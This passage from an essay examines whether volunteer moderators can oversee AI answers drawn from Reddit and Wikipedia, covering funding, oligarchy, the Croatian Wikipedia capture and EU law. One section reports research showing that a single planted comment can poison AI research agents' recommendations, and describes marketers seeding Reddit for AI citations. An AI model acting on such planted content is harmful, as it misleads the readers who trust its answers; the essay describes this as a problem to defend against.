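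Grants to communities avoid some of the problems of motive and employment, since nobody has to receive a personal payment. The same $3.3 million would fund 66 grants of $50,000. A medical subreddit could spend one on test questions, expert reviews or, given why moderators quit, a mediator. If it used the money to pay its own moderators regularly, those problems would return.

Most subreddits have no legal organisation that could hold funding, so someone else would have to manage it. A company could also stop funding a community that criticised its AI. Li, Hecht and Chancellor suggest taxing companies according to how much volunteer work they rely on. A public body could fund grants from such a tax, and the company could not withdraw them.

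Paid specialists working under a community's direction would deal better with a shortage of expertise. The community would help choose the specialist and set the standard for an acceptable answer, and the specialist would apply that standard. If 40 of the subreddit's 400 daily answers mention a dose, a pharmacist spending three minutes on each could check them in two hours a day. At $60 an hour, this would cost $43,800 a year. The legal position would also be simpler, because the specialist is openly an employee or contractor and the moderators' role does not change.

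Li, Hecht and Chancellor report that some moderators have said they would like Reddit to hire paid moderators to supplement them. Others might resent doing the dull work for free alongside someone on a salary. The larger difficulty is that whoever pays a pharmacist to do this work can dismiss them, so a university or charity would be a safer employer than the company whose AI the pharmacist criticises.

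Formal recognition costs little and seems to do some good. In an experiment published in 2017, the economist Jana Gallus gave a purely symbolic award to randomly chosen newcomers to the German Wikipedia. The share still active the following month was about a fifth higher among recipients than among similar newcomers who received no award. These newcomers were writing articles, though, and an award may mean less to an administrator who has to deal with abuse.

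Recognition can also bring new duties. *Pride and Professionalization in Volunteer Moderation* describes how the chat platform Discord worked with volunteer moderators on an initiative for Pride Month, when harassment of LGBTQ+ communities increases. Interviews with 11 moderators and the employee in charge suggested that the initiative depended on trust and formal ties that Discord had already built with its most active volunteers. A badge and an invitation carry little legal risk, but compulsory training and assigned duties make a programme more like AOL's.

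Better tools save volunteer moderators time without introducing pay. *AppealMod* (2023) describes a system that asked banned users for more information before a moderator saw their appeal. In a four-month randomised trial on a subreddit with over 29 million users, moderators read only 30% of the appeals and fewer than 10% of the abusive ones. They granted about as many appeals as in the control group, so the system seems to have discouraged mainly people who weren't serious.

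Requiring people to fill in a form worked because it took effort, but a chatbot can now fill it in for them. Chatbots also removed the natural limit that effort placed on the number of papers submitted to arXiv. Tools that treat effort as a sign of sincerity will probably become less useful, while those that gather records or group similar error reports should remain useful.

Combining better tools with paid specialists looks most promising, because the tools reduce routine work and the specialists supply knowledge that volunteers may lack. A platform can do both without having to set a price on the work its moderators already do for free.

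### Whether platforms should ask this of volunteers

A serious objection to relying on volunteers is that it passes a safety duty from the company to unpaid people, who have the least money and information. The company chooses to publish AI answers, makes money from them and knows more than any outsider about how they go wrong. If it expects moderators to catch the mistakes, it may also release a worse product sooner and blame them for any they miss. Volunteers can stop work, as Stack Exchange's did in 2023, but then nobody is protecting the readers.

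The best reply is to give volunteers the right to intervene but no duty to do so. The company would still have to test its AI, pay for routine checks and take responsibility for harm. The AI would not give high-risk answers on a community's pages if nobody there was available to review them. Without such a rule, the AI keeps answering whether or not anyone is checking. Readers would lose some good answers under the rule, but a shortage of volunteers would also hurt the company, which would give it a reason to hire people.

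Rules can make checking AI answers someone else's job, but volunteers may still feel responsible for it. A former administrator of the French Wikipedia told Asikin-Garmager and colleagues about worrying for months over not doing enough, and finally stepping down: "It was me who thought it was not responsible to stay." A moderator who knows that a parent may be about to act on a wrong dose will find it hard to log off.

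## Who holds the moderators to account

Accountability means answering to the people affected. A moderator who lies awake over a wrong dose has a conscience but is not necessarily accountable. When a community has power over AI, the people affected become harder to identify.

### Whose interests count

The moderators of a medical subreddit affect its regular members, readers who arrive from a search engine and leave after one page, and people who never visit but ask a chatbot that draws on the community's pages. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports on Cornell University research in which AI research tools cited sites written by users in about half of all queries. Hal Triedman, one of the researchers, said these tools increasingly rely on "the judgment and taste of subreddit moderators or Wikipedia editors".

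The three groups can want different things. Members tired of questions about fever may want moderators to delete them. A parent who arrives from a search engine then finds nothing, and a chatbot may take its answer from a less careful forum.

Only members have any say over moderators, and few of them take part. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reports that Croatian Wikipedia has averaged 181 active editors a month since 2016, and that readers use about four million devices a month to visit it. That is about one editor for every 22,000 devices. Fewer than 50 people voted on English Wikipedia's March 2026 rule against AI text.

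There is still a good case for letting the volunteers who do the work decide. They know which rules they can enforce, and they have to clean up after a bad one. Most readers have never seen the problem a rule is meant to solve, and a company could easily flood an open vote with its supporters. But the case is much stronger for rules about how volunteers spend their time than for a decision to hide AI answers from everyone else, because readers who lose a useful answer are harmed most.

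### How a few people come to run things

In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that as a voluntary organisation grows, a small group of leaders takes control, and their interests drift away from those of the members. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy". Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested it on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, a company whose volunteer-written sites work much like Wikipedia. Their data covered every edit from 2004 to April 2010.

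The findings mostly supported the law. For each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a wiki's number of contributors, the odds that it would appoint a new administrator were 19% lower. As wikis grew, administrators also did more of the administrative editing and reverted experienced members more often. A wiki with 1% more accounts had about 5% more of these reverts, after accounting for how much experienced members edited.

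Each result could have an innocent explanation. A large wiki may already have enough administrators, and changes to a well-developed article are more likely to make it worse. The three results together are harder to explain that way. Still, the results are averages, and Shaw and Hill note that some wikis were more democratic than others.

Nathan Schneider, a media scholar, partly blames software. In *Implicit Feudalism* (2021), an essay for the University of Colorado Boulder, he compares online groups unfavourably with his mother's garden club, which has eight pages of bylaws that members can consult when they disagree. Most online groups have an administrator who can silence or expel anyone, and members cannot vote that person out. Schneider calls this "implicit feudalism" and traces it to early bulletin boards, which often ran on a computer in the operator's home, so users were in effect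 guests. He argues that after AOL's legal trouble over its community leaders, power over other users became the expected reward for moderating.

Reddit does not require its moderators to face elections. *PolicyKit* (2020) argues that most communities adopt whatever form of government their platform's software makes easy.

Members can still complain. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) distinguishes "affective voice", such as a debate, which may persuade the people in charge, from "effective voice", such as a vote, which binds them. Most subreddits offer only affective voice. Unhappy members can also leave and start a rival subreddit for free, but search engines and chatbots may keep using the old one for years.

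### What members say about their moderators

Two large studies used members' public comments to find out how they regard their moderators. For *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024), Weld, Leibmann and colleagues collected 1.89 million posts and comments about moderators, written in 8,477 subreddits between January 2020 and June 2021. They trained a language model to sort these by attitude, and it agreed with human labels 72% of the time. It classed about 9% as positive, 40% as negative and the rest as neutral.

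Leibmann and colleagues applied the same method to 3.8 million posts and comments spanning more than five years. They report that 11% were positive and 32% negative, with little change over time. These figures are probably milder because they are averaged across communities, which gives less weight to the largest subreddits, where people complain most.

People rarely write a post to say that moderation is fine, so these numbers don't measure approval. Comparisons between communities are more informative. In Weld and colleagues' data, tiny communities used about six times as much positive language about their moderators as huge ones. Communities with fewer than five posts and comments a day for each moderator used 2.5 times as much as those with more than 100. Asking the same moderators to check AI answers as well could therefore make members view them less favorably.

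Users' opinions of moderators also depend on who is appointed. When a community appointed someone who had been active there and elsewhere on Reddit, and who stayed active afterwards, the positive share of comments about moderators rose by 2.5 percentage points. When the new moderator was active in none of these ways, that share fell by half a point. Open recruitment, which sometimes includes an election, made opinion more divided, raising the positive and negative shares by about three points each.

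Stricter moderation generally went with more complaints, except in news communities, where members complained less when moderators removed somewhat more content. Leibmann and colleagues examined 6,645 cases in which a community added a rule, and found that opinion of moderation improved slightly, then returned to its earlier level after about six months.

Moderators could have distorted Weld and colleagues' data by deleting criticism. The researchers checked 263,657 removed items and found that only about one in a hundred mentioned moderators. This suggests that deletions did little to distort the data, but critics could still be more likely to have their posts removed. If only one in a thousand posts overall mentions moderators, a post that mentions them is about ten times as likely as the average post to be removed.

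Popularity is also a poor guide to whether someone should oversee AI. A pharmacist who hides a convenient but dangerous answer may annoy everyone who wanted it. These studies also leave out readers who never post and people who know the community only through a chatbot.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

The worst known failure of volunteer self-government on Wikipedia occurred in the Croatian edition and lasted about a decade. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people about it, including editors of that edition and of the Serbian edition, which faced similar pressure but largely avoided the same failure.

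Croatian Wikipedia's founding editors became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second group of administrators took over. For a time, one of them was almost the only active bureaucrat, so he controlled who else could become an administrator. Another built a personal following, coordinated with allies in private chat channels and installed friendly administrators. He also installed two "checkusers", volunteers who can see technical data that reveals when one person is using several accounts. One of these checkusers later fabricated such data, according to a volunteer who handled misconduct cases across Wikipedia. The group used fake accounts to rig administrator elections.

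Croatian Wikipedia's administrators introduced far-right bias and disinformation. One example was the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the Croatian fascists who governed a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020 the article called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp" and gave deniers' much lower estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians' work. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called it a concentration and extermination camp.

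Editors who objected had little recourse. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that the administrators behaved "like medieval lords". One administrator cited a policy against hate speech to block somebody for pointing out the far-right bias. Other administrators repeatedly deleted an editor's work on LGBT subjects over technicalities of language or style.

*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in The Signpost, dates editors' complaints to about 2007 and press reports to 2010. Volunteers eventually did most of the work of removing the group. By 2020 many of the administrators had lost their positions, and that November editors banned their leader from all Wikimedia Foundation projects through a request for comment open to every edition. The following June, the Foundation published an outside expert's report, which warned that the banned administrators might return under new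 names. The Foundation's head of trust and safety conceded that it "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks".

Serbian Wikipedia had about as many readers and an equally nationalist environment. But its founders gave administrator rights to anyone who stayed for a month, so no faction could keep others out. It had rules for removing administrators and required voters' accounts to be at least three months old. Editors described its community as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers, which made it hard for either side to take over.

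This comparison counts somewhat against Schneider's emphasis on software, because both editions ran on the same program. He names Wikipedia as an exception to feudalism, yet one edition became feudal. The explanation is still tentative, because Serbian Wikipedia also had more active editors (318 a month against 181) and the interviewees already knew how the two editions had turned out.

A small community with authority over AI in its language could abuse that authority in the same way, and the abuse could be harder to notice. A reader who doubted the Jasenovac article could check its history or open the English version, but someone who gets two sentences from an AI assistant may not know which article they came from. Limiting the community to hiding bad answers would not be safe either, because the Croatian administrators kept control by deleting and blocking.

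A safer arrangement would let a small community hide an answer immediately but require people from elsewhere to confirm a lasting block. The outside expert similarly recommended that the Croatian edition choose its administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions. Several medical subreddits could share a panel of reviewers. The outsiders would know less about the language or the subject and would sometimes be wrong, but a local faction could not appoint them all.

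### Buying influence over AI answers

Someone can shape AI answers without taking over a community. Reddit is one of the sources chatbots cite most often, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), so a favourable comment there can reach far more people than those who read the thread. Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that a single planted comment can be enough to change what AI tools recommend.

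Moderators cannot easily stop this, because a paid restaurant recommendation may look exactly like a sincere one. Some have tried. EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* describes a subreddit about business software that banned promotional posts, and one about jewellery that warned its members after a retailer advertised for a "Reddit strategy manager".

Votes can also be bought. Reddit removes nearly two million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). Moderators cannot see who cast a vote, so the company has to catch fake ones itself, and the number it misses is unknown.

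TechCentral.ie reports that some marketers' clients have set up their own subreddits to get around moderation. This is a serious problem for any plan that gives communities authority over AI in their subject. Under such a plan, a company that sells supplements could start a supplements subreddit, appoint its own staff as moderators and become the official judge of AI answers about its products. Platforms should therefore grant authority over AI based on a community's record and independence, rather than give it to anyone who creates a forum.

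AI developers could remove much of the incentive by giving more weight to reliable sources. Tingwei Zhang, one of the Cornell researchers, told 404 Media that AI tools treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same, and that the problem was more for AI companies to solve.

### Which safeguards exist

None of the three sites has a full set of safeguards against bad moderators, and most of those that exist predate AI.

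| Safeguard | Reddit | English Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Optional; moderators decide | Yes, or a request for adminship | Yes, on most sites |
| Fixed terms | No | No, but editors can petition for a recall | No; moderators serve for life unless removed |
| Published reasons | Optional; logs are private by default | Public log of administrators' actions | Partly; the signs used to identify AI text are secret |
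| Appeals | Usually to the same moderators | To other administrators, then the Arbitration Committee | To the site's meta board or staff |
| Conflicts of interest | Moderators may not take payment or favours for their decisions | Paid editors must disclose who pays them; administrators should not act in their own disputes | Users must disclose links to products they promote |
| Outside audit | Of the company, under EU law | Of the foundation, under EU law | No comparable requirement known |

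Elections are the most obvious safeguard, but the Croatian group rigged them. Elections need rules about who may vote, and someone outside the community must be able to check for fake accounts. Members may also elect the most popular candidate rather than the one who knows the most about medicines.

Fixed terms would limit the damage a badly chosen moderator could do. Weld and colleagues put the average Reddit moderator's tenure at more than four years. A two-year term for overseeing AI would be reasonable, with the option to stand again because experienced volunteers are scarce.

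Published reasons and outside appeals would be more help to someone who has lost a useful answer. If moderators hide an AI answer about paracetamol drops, they should say which fact was wrong and link to the evidence. Appeals should go to people who did not make the decision, which a subreddit often cannot guarantee when it handles them itself.

Moderators with power over AI should also declare what they sell and who employs them. A pharmacist who works for the maker of a medicine may be an excellent reviewer of most answers, but should let someone else review a comparison with a rival product. Moderators can declare an employer without publishing a name if the platform or a trusted outsider confirms the details.

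### What stays with the platform in law

A company keeps its legal duties even when volunteers have authority over moderation. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act puts the strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users there. Reddit declared 57.2 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), and the European Commission designated Reddit a "very large online platform" on 31 August 2026. Wikipedia has had the same status since 2023.

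Reddit has until about the end of the year to comply with the additional rules. They require it to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from its service and algorithms, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Reddit must also have an independent audit every year and give researchers access to data in certain cases, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to face the EU's strictest platform rules*. The auditors will examine the company, but nobody will audit the moderators of r/familymedicine.

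The Act's rules on complaints already applied to Reddit. When a platform removes someone's post or suspends their account, it must give reasons and let them complain free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, so a platform cannot leave them entirely to software. A user who is still unhappy can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding. But the Act defines content moderation as something providers do, so it is unclear how far these rights cover a ban by an unpaid volunteer.

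The Act also creates "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first. A national regulator grants the status to bodies that have relevant expertise, are independent of platforms and report accurately. They must publish a yearly account of their work, and the regulator can withdraw the status if their work is poor. Volunteer overseers of AI could use a similar system, because it gives priority to people with a good record and requires them to maintain it.

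A subreddit's moderators would struggle to qualify. They rarely have a legal organisation, and a regulator might doubt their independence from a company that can dismiss them at will. A pharmacists' association would have a better chance, but its reports would get priority only when they concern illegal content, and a wrong dose recommended by an AI is probably not illegal in itself. Reddit's duty to assess risks also covers public health, so the company has to consider that danger whether or not a moderator reports it.

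People who get a community's advice through a chatbot have fewer formal rights. The Commission designated ChatGPT on the same day as Reddit, but as a search engine. OpenAI must therefore assess systemic risks too, although the Act's rules on complaints and trusted flaggers apply to platforms, not search engines. A parent who gets a bad answer from ChatGPT based on a subreddit's page can report it to OpenAI, but has no vote in the subreddit and may not know the answer came from there.
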